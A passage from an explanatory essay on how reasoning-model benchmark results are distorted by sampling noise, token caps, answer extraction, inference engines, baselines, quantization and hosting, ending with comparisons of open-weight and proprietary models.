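Of the nine reinforcement-trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Hochlehnert and colleagues found only DeepScaleR clearly better than its starting model across the tests. One of their arguments, that the improvements on AIME 2024 lie within the range of the starting model's individual runs, is too strict, because an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. Judged by the sampling noise in ten-run averages, STILL-3's 6-point lead is about 2.6 standard errors. But when Tu and colleagues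 ran STILL-3 and its starting model 32 times per problem, the lead shrank to 0.3 points (31.5% against 31.2%).

Reinforcement learning from a base model produced more reliable gains, especially on MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. But Oat-Zero gained 7 points on AIME 2024 and none on AIME 2025, which was released after Qwen2.5-Math. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, though 2024 problems leaking into the training data could produce the same pattern. They also conclude that ordinary instruction tuning still worked better than nearly all of these methods. This is true on MATH-500, but on AIME 2024 Oat-Zero scored 12 points higher than Alibaba's instruction-tuned model.

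The largest and most consistent gains came from fine-tuning on reasoning traces, which raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 12.3% to as much as 53.0% on AIME 2024. This doesn't make fine-tuning on traces better than reinforcement learning in general, because the traces came from larger models and the evaluators capped the Qwen2.5-Math models at 4,096 tokens, while most other models had 32,768. Reinforcement learning also improved after these early attempts. In tests by Tu and colleagues, the second ProRL model scored 51.8% on AIME 2024, 20 points above R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

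Some of the gains that held up shrank as the number of attempts grew, while others increased. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR, which was trained with reinforcement learning, led its starting model by 9.0 points with one attempt but only 0.2 with ten. The lead of s1.1-7B, which was trained on traces, grew from 5.7 to 13.5 points. Yue and colleagues found the same contrast between reinforcement learning and distillation.

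### Cut-off answers and misread ones

A token cap that is too low can make a capable model look incapable. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B without thinking on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and changed only the cap:

| Token cap | Accuracy | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
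| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With its output capped at eight tokens, the model got credit for one problem. With a cap of 256 tokens, it finished only 41% of its answers but scored 52%, so on at least a tenth of the problems its answer was cut off after the right number had appeared.

A generous cap on answer length adds few tokens, because a model stops when it has finished. When Verma raised the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the average answer grew from 290 to 293 tokens. Seven final answers changed, none from wrong to right.

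With thinking on and a cap of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 8.4%. It used all 256 tokens on thinking and never began its answer, so the few responses marked correct presumably got credit for numbers in the unfinished working. A careless evaluator could conclude from this result that thinking lowers the model's score by 43 points. The 700-token budget in Ma and colleagues' experiment was a milder case of the same problem.

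The share of answers that hit the cap shows whether the cap has distorted a comparison, and Verma recommends reporting that share with every score. He also recommends raising the cap on a separate set of problems until almost no answers hit it.

After a model responds, a program has to find the final answer in the text. Verma scored one saved set of Qwen3-8B's responses to GSM8K with three rules. Taking the last number in the response gave a score of 90.37%. Accepting only a number after the marker "####" gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign near the end, gave 54.59% because it often picked up an intermediate result.

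The tank problem from the first section shows how this can happen. Its short solution contains "18 − 3 = 15 litres a minute" before the final answer of 12 minutes, so a rule that took the first number after an equals sign would mark it wrong. Long reasoning traces contain many more of these intermediate results. But reasoning training usually teaches a model to present its final answer in a fixed form. Verma did not compare reasoning and non-reasoning models, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of model a poor rule affects more.

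Scoring rules with the same name may differ between experiments. Under the "strict" rule with a 512-token cap, Qwen3-8B scored 92.04% in the first experiment and 87.87% in the second, which suggests that the prompt or the scoring code differed.

Some programs score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D at a fixed position after the prompt, without letting it write anything. Qwen3-14B scored 77.2% on a sample of MMLU when it wrote its answer, but 21.1%, slightly worse than guessing, when the program read the probabilities at a position that did not suit the model's prompt format. Even when it works properly, this method prevents a reasoning model from reasoning before it answers.

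### The software that runs the model

An inference engine is the program that loads a model's weights and generates its output. Two engines should produce the same text from the same weights, but in practice they often don't. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five popular engines with a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers. They fixed the weights, prompts, hardware and numerical precision, always took the most probable token, and sent one request at a time. These are the GSM8K scores for four of their models:

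| Model | Reference | LMDeploy | Ollama | Spread over all engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78.5 | 73.5 | 61.9 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 94.4 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2 | 84.5 | 74.3 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 0.4 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, had the scores that varied most between engines. Its scores on vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp were all within 0.3 points of the reference, so the variation came from Ollama. Qwen3 Thinking, also a reasoning model, hardly varied at all, while Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, lost 10 points on Ollama. Reasoning training is therefore a poor predictor of how much the engine affects a model's score on this test.

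Two hidden defaults caused most of the drop in scores. Ollama and LMDeploy added a start-of-text token to a prompt that the researchers had already formatted. Removing the extra token raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score by 7.4 points on Ollama and 4.7 on LMDeploy. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. This can keep ordinary prose from repeating itself, but a calculation has to repeat its numbers and symbols. Switching the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. The two gains on Ollama add up to more than the whole gap, so the effects must overlap.

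Qwen3 4B escaped both problems. Its prompt format has no start-of-text token, and changing the penalty setting made no difference to its score.

The remaining differences come from rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this small change can alter which one the engine picks, after which all the later text may differ. On GPQA Diamond, Pape and colleagues found that a single optimisation of this kind could move scores by up to 3.5 points, in no consistent direction.

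That is enough to reverse a close comparison. On the reference program, Qwen3 4B, which the paper classes as a standard model, beat the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GPQA by 35.9% to 33.3%. On LMDeploy, the reasoning model led by 35.9% to 35.4%, a difference of one question out of 198. Changes of this size would not reverse a 40-point gap on AIME.

Readers often can't check which engine a study used. Among 2,257 conference papers that ran models locally and released no code, only 36% named the engine.

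### What greedy decoding contributes

All the engine scores above come from greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token and is equivalent to a temperature of zero. Evaluators use it to make results repeatable, but it can send some reasoning models into loops. To check whether it caused the 16.6-point spread, Pape and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test at a temperature of 0.7. The spread stayed nearly the same, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still scored 61.7% on Ollama.

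Greedy decoding doesn't seem to explain the model's modest reference score either, since accuracy fell slightly at the higher temperature. Zhang and colleagues measured 79.0% on GSM8K for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter model scored here, so something else in the set-up may be lowering the larger model's score.

In this tightly controlled set-up, most engines gave the same score in all twelve runs, but two engines that are each this consistent can still give different scores from each other. When Verma changed only the attention software inside a single engine, the generated text changed for 39 to 55% of prompts.

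Results are harder to repeat on a commercial service, because the user doesn't control the hardware or the other requests that share it. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each of their set-ups 30 times on tests that ranged from science problems to writing sonnets. In a subset run at several temperatures, scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more. On HotpotQA, a test of multi-step factual questions, o4-mini scored higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs, so someone who ran each model once would miss o4-mini's lead about one time in eight.

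Greedy decoding (temperature zero) can also lower accuracy. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that higher temperatures generally gave their models better scores, although the scores also varied more. DeepSeek tests its distilled models at a temperature of 0.6, while several developers of rival models reported results at zero, so the differences between their published scores include the effect of temperature.

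### Understated baselines

A measured gain can also be too large because the starting score is too low. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. The seven included one on training with a single example, three that rewarded a model for its own confidence, and *Spurious Rewards*. The researchers compared each paper's score for the model before reinforcement learning with Alibaba's official figures or with the standardised results from Hochlehnert and colleagues, and did not re-run any models themselves.

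In most of the papers, the starting score was well below these figures, and in several the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when tested properly. Chandak and colleagues conclude that better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could have produced much of the improvement without any training. They acknowledge that some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to trained models tested without them.

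Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while *Spurious Rewards* reported a starting score of 49.4%. Using the higher figure as the baseline reduces the gain from random rewards from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 points to 14.2.

A reader on a discussion forum raised a good objection to the post. A better testing procedure might add about 15 points to every score, including those of the trained models, and then the gains would be as large as the papers reported. Checking this would require testing each model before and after training in the same way. The post's writers agreed that this would be ideal, but said that to their knowledge the papers had not released the trained models. They argued only that if changing the settings alone can raise accuracy, a higher score after training is weak evidence of better reasoning. The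 reader concluded that the papers gave too little evidence for their claims, which does not show that the claims were wrong.

The better procedure is unlikely to add a flat 15 points to every score, at least for models trained with correct rewards. Adding 15 points to the trained model's 78.5% would put it above 93%, but Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested three other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, which scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, close to the 78.5% in *Spurious Rewards*. The better procedure evidently helps the untrained model much more than the trained ones, probably because the trained ones had already learned to finish and format their answers. By this estimate, training with correct rewards adds 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, about half of what *Spurious Rewards* reported. Nobody has made the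 same check for random rewards.

### Unequal budgets and extra attempts

Some papers compare a trained model's pass@k with a baseline's pass@1. For a model that solves every problem 30% of the time, reporting pass@5 after training and pass@1 before it would show a 53-point gain even if the training had done nothing. To see how much published scores depend on such choices, Tu and colleagues re-tested well-known models with the same prompts, answer checker and token budget, averaging 32 attempts per problem:

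| Model | Published score, AIME 2024 | Re-tested score |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| Polaris-7B | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| First ProRL model | 48.1 | 45.6 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the starting model for the first three, scored 31.2% in the same tests. Open-RS3's gain therefore disappears, as it did for Hochlehnert and colleagues, while DeepScaleR still scores 7 points higher than the starting model. Some published scores were too low. The first ProRL model scored 8.7 points below its published result on Minerva but 6.4 points above it on AMC 2023.

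Careful re-evaluations also disagree with each other. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 20.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, and Tu and colleagues measured 15.6%. One paper used ten runs and the other 32, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the 5-point gap. Different prompts may explain it, since base models are especially sensitive to the prompt. It is therefore unsafe to estimate the gain from training by subtracting one paper's baseline from a trained model's score in another, even when both papers are careful.

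None of this comes close to removing the gap between thinking on and off. When Tu and colleagues switched on Qwen3-4B's thinking under the common conditions, its score rose from 21.9% to 72.4% on AIME 2024 and from 17.9% to 62.6% on AIME 2025. The 50.5-point gain on AIME 2024 is about 6 points larger than Wang and colleagues found for the same model. That difference is roughly as large as many of the gains claimed for new training methods, but small compared with the gain from thinking.

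A score can also rise because a model leaves fewer questions unanswered. Suppose a model answers 200 of 300 questions, gets 40% of those right and declines the rest. Its score is 80 out of 300, or 27%. A second model does equally well on those 200 but guesses at the other 100 and gets 10 right. It scores 30% but gives 90 more wrong answers.

Tu and colleagues found this pattern on factual questions, where they separated the questions that both models had answered from the rest:

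| Model | Questions not answered | Accuracy on questions both answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 102 | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76 | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% |

The distilled models answered far more questions but were no more accurate on the shared ones, and their confidence was further from their accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 improved on both measures, so reasoning training does not always have this drawback. A question counted as "unanswered" if the program could not find an answer, which may include formatting failures as well as refusals.

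A blind guess almost never succeeds on AIME, so this effect can explain very little of the gap there. It matters more for multiple-choice questions, and for anyone who prefers no answer to a wrong one.

### Auditing a comparison from August 2026

Powers, Seum and Slhoub (2026), in *More Accurate or More Efficient?*, compared three small models that run on personal computers: Google's Gemma3:4b, Microsoft's Phi3:3.8b and Alibaba's Qwen3:4b. They used 1,902 questions in three sets and ran everything through Ollama on one machine.

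| Model | Grade 8 mathematics | Calculus I | Advanced probability and statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3:4b | 67.5% | 86.4% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3:4b | 78.3% | 79.4% | 97.4% |
| Phi3:3.8b | 2.5% | 28.9% | 10.4% |

The statistics are sound. All three models answered the same questions, and Powers and colleagues compared them with McNemar's test, finding every difference significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. But a paired test accounts only for chance, so a set-up that favours one model could still produce a significant difference.

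The researchers instructed Qwen3, a hybrid model, not to think, after early trials in which thinking used up much of the token budget before the model reached its final answer. The small context window may explain this. The researchers allowed up to 16,384 tokens of output but set the window, which has to hold both the question and the output, to 4,096. Once the window is full, an inference engine has to stop or drop earlier text, so the 16,384-token limit could not work as intended.

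In the tests by Tu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B's median output on MATH problems with thinking on was 5,076 tokens, so more than half of those answers would not have fitted in the window. School exercises may need fewer tokens, but the apparent drawback of thinking was probably due, at least in part, to the window's size.

It is also unclear whether thinking was off. Powers and colleagues downloaded the model under the default name "qwen3:4b" and did not keep the identifier of the exact file. The file behind that name can change, and in December 2025 Ollama's *qwen3:4b* page showed that it had changed about two months earlier. By then Alibaba had released a newer 4-billion-parameter version that supports only thinking, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3 4B Thinking 2507 GGUF* page. An instruction not to think might have had no effect on that version.

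The recorded output lengths don't establish whether Qwen3:4b ran with thinking on. Its median output was between 1,131 and 1,277 tokens on the three sets, close to the 1,289 that Tu and colleagues measured on MATH with thinking off. But Verma found that the larger Qwen3-8B averaged only about 290 tokens on primary-school problems without thinking, so more than 1,100 is a lot for Grade 8 mathematics if thinking was off.

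The study does not report how many answers the context limit cut off. It records almost no cases in which the program failed to find an answer, but the program's fallback rules accept any suitable number in the text, so an unfinished solution could count as a wrong answer.

The scores suggest other measurement problems. Both stronger models did far better on advanced statistics than on Grade 8 mathematics, and their weakest Grade 8 category was expressions and equations, where a right answer can take several forms. Phi3's 2.5% is even harder to believe. Powers and colleagues suspect that their prompt did not match Phi3's prompt format, and they warn against reading its scores as a measure of ability. Ollama's hidden defaults are another possible cause, since they list their temperature and other sampling settings but no repetition penalty.

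Gemma gave about three times as many correct answers per watt-hour as Qwen, mostly because its answers were much shorter. This helps someone choose between these two configurations, but it can't show whether thinking is worth the extra energy. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B enough tokens, thinking raised its score on MATH from 84.3% to 96.3%. With a context window of about 17,000 tokens, the 16,384-token limit would have taken effect, and Powers and colleagues could have compared thinking on and off, which they list as future work.

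## Comparing open-weight and proprietary reasoning models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. A proprietary model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and users send it questions over the internet. Chance, token limits and scoring rules affect results for both kinds, but comparing them is harder still because the evaluator has much more control over the open-weight model.

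| | Open weights, run by the evaluator | Open weights, run by a host | Proprietary service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model | A fixed file | Whatever version the host loads | A version name, at best |
| Numerical precision | The evaluator's choice | Not always disclosed | Unknown |
| Thinking | Readable and editable | Usually readable | Often hidden or summarised |
| Sampling settings | Free | Sometimes fixed | Often fixed |
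| Model size | Known | Known | Usually secret |
| Tools and extra attempts | Only those the evaluator adds | Usually the same | Hard to rule out |

Few people can run the largest open models themselves. Willison notes that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, these would take up about 1.4 terabytes. Most users therefore buy access from a host, a company that runs the model.

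### One model, many hosts

*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120B, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models. The best and worst differed by 9.5 points on AIME 2025 and by 4.8 points on a composite of several tests. Their slowest responses differed by a factor of 2.9.

Chance could account for much of the 9.5-point AIME range among the 19 hosts, so their true differences are probably smaller. If all 19 were equally good, the highest score would typically exceed the lowest by about 3.7 times the standard deviation of a single score, so a standard deviation of 2.6 points would be enough to produce the whole range. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that one small model's AIME score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs, which would fall to 2.4 points for an average of four runs.

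Some of the differences are systematic. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts offering a similar number of models could support different variants and context windows, and that the same model ran at different speeds on different hosts. A small context window can cut a reasoning model off before it answers. Most hosts' prices were close to the developer's own, so a buyer can't rely on price to identify a weaker service.

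Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes frequent reports of odd benchmark scores after the company released Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot traced many of them to wrong sampling settings, so it fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for thinking mode on its own service. It then found a large difference between its service and a third party's on one benchmark, and after testing various hosts it concluded that such differences were widespread. Moonshot has an interest in that conclusion because it sells access to its own models, but it released the tests so that others can repeat them.

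One of those tests is AIME 2025. It can show whether two hosts are running the same weights equally well, even though the leading models score too high for it to rank them and may have seen the problems. Kimi K2.6 averaged 98.4% over 32 runs on Moonshot's service, or about 15 failures in 960 attempts. A host scoring 95% would fail 48 times. Moonshot chose the test because it requires long outputs, which expose serving faults that short benchmarks miss.

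Hosting can also put open models at a disadvantage in less obvious ways. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where people compare answers from different models. The site's open-weight models at first ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question, whereas proprietary models usually come with one. The operators tried to avoid heavily compressed models, but they could not always tell what a host was running.

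### Compressed weights

Hosts compress a model by quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, a 4-bit number can take 16, and a 2-bit number can take 4. Each small group of weights usually has its own scale, so the four values differ from group to group. Qwen3-32B takes up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 8 at 2 bits. Each token also costs the host less to generate, because the computer reads less from memory.

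In June 2026, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, compared 16-bit and 2-bit versions of two Qwen3 reasoning models, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens:

| Model and test | 16-bit score | 2-bit score | 2-bit runs that finished thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 93.0% | 65.0% | 84.2% |
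| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2026 | 70.0% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 96.1% | 52.7% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 92.4% | 17.2% | 23.6% |

Compressing Qwen3-32B, the larger model, barely reduced its accuracy on the primary-school problems in GSM8K, but its correct answers on AIME fell from 21 to 5. Each figure comes from a single run, though chance could not produce drops of that size. Tested on GSM8K alone, the compressed model would have seemed nearly as good as the original.

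The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that the compressed models often fell into loops. Some repeated themselves before reaching any answer, while others reached one and then kept checking and restating it until they ran out of tokens. In the three worst-affected combinations of model and test, the average length rose from 9,111 tokens to 24,978. In a larger group with milder damage, the 2-bit models took about four times as long per problem as the 16-bit ones, even though they generated each token faster.

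A low token limit hides much of the harm from compression, because it cuts the loops short. On GPQA Diamond, raising the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens improved the score of the 16-bit version of Qwen3-32B, while the 2-bit version wrote far more and scored about the same. An evaluator who set a low limit would therefore underestimate both how much accuracy compression loses and how much time it adds.

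At 4 bits, scores fell much less. With the NVFP4 format, the 32-billion-parameter model's average over all the tests fell from 86.2% to 85.3%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's fell from 84.8% to 80.9%. Those averages include easy common-sense questions, and the losses were mostly on harder tests such as AIME and GPQA Diamond.

The number of bits a host uses is hard to interpret without knowing which format the developer released. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists a 4-bit format among Kimi K3's own features, so a host running that model at 4 bits is not necessarily degrading it. Alimaskina and colleagues tested no instruction-tuned models, so their results can't show whether compression harms reasoning models more than non-reasoning ones. Small errors have more room to accumulate in long working, but the problems that need long working are also harder, so the two effects are difficult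 to separate.

### What a proprietary service hides

If those Qwen models had been proprietary, with hidden thinking, an evaluator would have seen only wrong or missing answers and a large bill. Hidden thinking also rules out several of the experiments described earlier, such as filling in the thinking block or checking whether a correct answer followed from sound reasoning.

It can be hard to tell how much reasoning a proprietary model did. In October 2026, OpenAI released preprints on 372 open mathematical problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. They estimated very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens per result, based on OpenAI's statement that each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation on average.

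Users often cannot change the sampling settings, either. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in a row, then repeated part of the test on ten of them. Nine of the ten offered no temperature control, though the ten were not a random sample. Moonshot also fixes the settings for its open-weight models on its own service, but users can run the weights elsewhere with different settings.

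Proprietary services can also change. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by calling pinned versions, names that should always refer to the same model. Outsiders can't verify this against the model file, but the counting test offers a rough check. Each model counts correctly up to some length and then fails abruptly. When Dai and Fan rescanned the region around that failure point five times, its standard deviation was only 0.7 to 6% in the nine models without temperature control. If the failure point is quite different in repeated scans a month later, something in the service has probably changed.

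Companies usually keep the size of their proprietary models secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether such a model leads because of better reasoning training or because it is much larger. In the data behind its comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI lists training compute of 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both with the confidence label "Likely", but gives no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

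A proprietary answer may also come from more than one model call. The operators of the French site point out that they can't verify whether such an answer comes from the language model alone or also involves routing and tools. Extra attempts matter most, because if a service makes k attempts and can pick out a correct one, its apparent pass@1 is really pass@k. For an earlier round of the research-mathematics tests described below, OpenAI said that people had chosen some of its answers as the best of a few attempts, which readers could not have learned from the proofs alone.

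### Effort labels

Many open-weight and proprietary reasoning models now have effort settings, but comparing them at the same setting may be misleading. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) tested several open-weight models at different effort levels on 1,440 problems in formal argument, such as working out which claims still stand after others have defeated their support. A program checked the answers.

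| Model | Low | Medium | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.2% | 16.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.4% | 21.5% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 28.4% | 29.4% | 39.2% |

GPT-OSS 20B at its highest reasoning setting easily beat GPT-OSS 120B at low and nearly matched it at medium. The labels also mean different things in different model families. Going from low to medium added about 10 points to each GPT-OSS model's score and 1 to Qwen's, whose top setting is "xhigh" rather than "high". These results are for logic problems, so the gains may differ in size on mathematics, but the settings aren't standardized across companies there either.

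Dai and Fan compared 77 hybrid models with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the median model used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in how far a model could count was zero. Counting identical items is an unusual task, because the answer without thinking is just a number and notes made along the way are hard to match to particular items. The comparison still shows that using many more tokens does not guarantee a better result.

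### The gap as a lag in time

A common measure of the gap between open-weight and proprietary models is how long ago a proprietary model first matched today's best open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this using the Progress Index, a general measure of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The proprietary leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

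The lag was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. An open model's lag grows by one day every day until a better open model replaces it, so the result depends on when it is measured. If a new open model arrived every 90 days and was always 64 days behind at launch, the lag would climb from 64 to 154 days before each replacement and average 109 days.

The method is also sensitive to small differences in score, because proprietary models improve in jumps. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored slightly above Claude Fable 5.1, Raschka would have compared it with a later proprietary model and found a shorter lag. The dates are those of public releases, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

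Epoch reports the average lag of open-weight models from January 1 to May 28, 2026, using its own index of many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It tested significance by recalculating the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

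Open-weight models lagged proprietary ones by an average of four months. The test is lenient, since an open model that scores lower in 94 of 100 resamples still counts as level. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Even this may understate the gap, according to Epoch AI. Leading laboratories hold back some of their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for one open model's cybersecurity skills and about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

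Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles. A leading laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. By their measurements, open models have taken half as long to catch up with each new generation. Open models would therefore look better if the lag were measured late in a cycle rather than just after a jump.

### Ten research problems

First Proof, a non-profit project, asks mathematicians for research problems they have solved without publishing the solutions, and gives those problems to AI systems. In the third round, which First Proof (2026) reported on October 14, five systems each had 24 hours to work on ten problems without human help. About thirty experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them.

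| System | Models used | Web search | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Five models from three companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, alone | GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort | No | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | No | 0 |

The models and effort levels come from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) records which systems could search the web and explains how proofs were graded. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a proof counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5.

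GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts cost $36, or about $5 for each problem it solved. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and solved two more problems than Astra alone, at an extra cost of about $926 for each additional problem. The Kimi system cost about $2,000, and the reviewers found major errors in everything it submitted.

Ten problems is a small sample, but chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Astra solved seven problems that the Kimi system failed, and the Kimi system solved none that Astra failed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1.6% of the time. The Kimi system's score of zero is an imprecise estimate of its ability, because a system able to solve a quarter of such problems would still fail all ten about 6% of the time.

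### Why the two results disagree

Part of the contradiction arises because the two sources assessed different models. Raschka's 93 days are for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas First Proof tested the older Kimi K3. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released on July 27, which corresponds to April 23, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. First Proof's reviewers judged Kimi K3 generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was released on December 11, 2025, 228 days before Kimi K3's weights, so their judgment implies a lag of more than 228 days. This is weaker evidence than a score, because GPT-5.2 Pro did not attempt the ten problems. But both figures are for Kimi K3, and the estimated lag in research mathematics is still more than twice as long.

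The harness may also have affected Kimi K3's score. Nobody ran the model without Humanize, so the zero is a result for the two combined. MerLean had access to GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone. With one attempt at each of ten problems, that difference may be due to luck, but it suggests that a harness does not always help. The Kimi system also had no web search, which could have found theorems to build on but not the solutions, which were unpublished.

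Some of the proprietary models were also newer than Kimi K3. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the models in ProofCouncil, came out about five weeks after Kimi K3's weights. But newer release dates can't explain why the reviewers placed Kimi K3 below a model from the previous December.

First Proof deducted marks for wrong proofs to encourage systems to withhold doubtful ones. Siege declined five problems and solved three of the other five. It might have solved one or two more without the deductions, so its total may understate what the model could do. The deductions do not explain the Kimi system's result, since proofs with major errors would not have counted as correct under any rules.

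The tests themselves probably matter most. A general index averages many tasks and gives a model credit for each one it gets right, whereas a proof fails if any essential step is wrong. A modest difference in reliability per step can therefore become a wide gap in the number of correct proofs, as in the Tower of Hanoi calculation.

Epoch's point about private benchmarks also fits, but it is only part of the explanation. Kimi K3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's private test of long office-type tasks, which Willison quotes, so new and unpublished problems are evidently not enough to make it perform badly. Difficulty in mathematics looks like a better explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also far behind GPT-6.1 Sol on MathArena's October questions from new papers.

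First Proof summarizes the gap in research mathematics as substantially wider than Epoch's four months. The evidence supports this, but not a specific number of months. It is too early to infer a trend from the project because both the problems and the marking changed between the second and third rounds, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes. First Proof plans to test open-weight and proprietary systems separately in January 2027 to find out how the open ones fail.

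### Distillation between companies

Some open-weight models have learned from proprietary ones, although all these comparisons treat the two groups as separate competitors. The web data for DeepSeek-V3-Base, for instance, included answers by OpenAI's models. A company can also deliberately distil a rival's model, and Cloutier and colleagues list distillation among the ways open models catch up.

Suppose a proprietary laboratory spends a year finding a method that raises its score from 50% to 70%, and an open-weight developer trains on the new model's outputs and reaches 70% four months later. The four-month lag measures how long it took to copy the result. Without the proprietary model, the open-weight developer might have needed the full year or more. This distinction is irrelevant to someone choosing a model today, but crucial for forecasting what open-weight developers would achieve if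 access to proprietary models ended.

Distillation also makes the two models' answers less independent. If a student has picked up its teacher's mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. A teacher that has memorised a leaked test can also pass on the solutions, so contamination may spread to a model whose developer never collected the test.

Open models also influence proprietary ones, because every proprietary laboratory has access to their methods and weights. Developers rarely publish enough information for outsiders to correct for the influence in either direction.

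Hiding a model's reasoning may limit how much a rival can copy. Griot and colleagues found that student models did much worse when trained on examples with the reasoning removed, and a company that sees only answers and summaries is in a similar position. This might help explain why open models trail further in research mathematics than on general indexes, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

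### A fairer comparison

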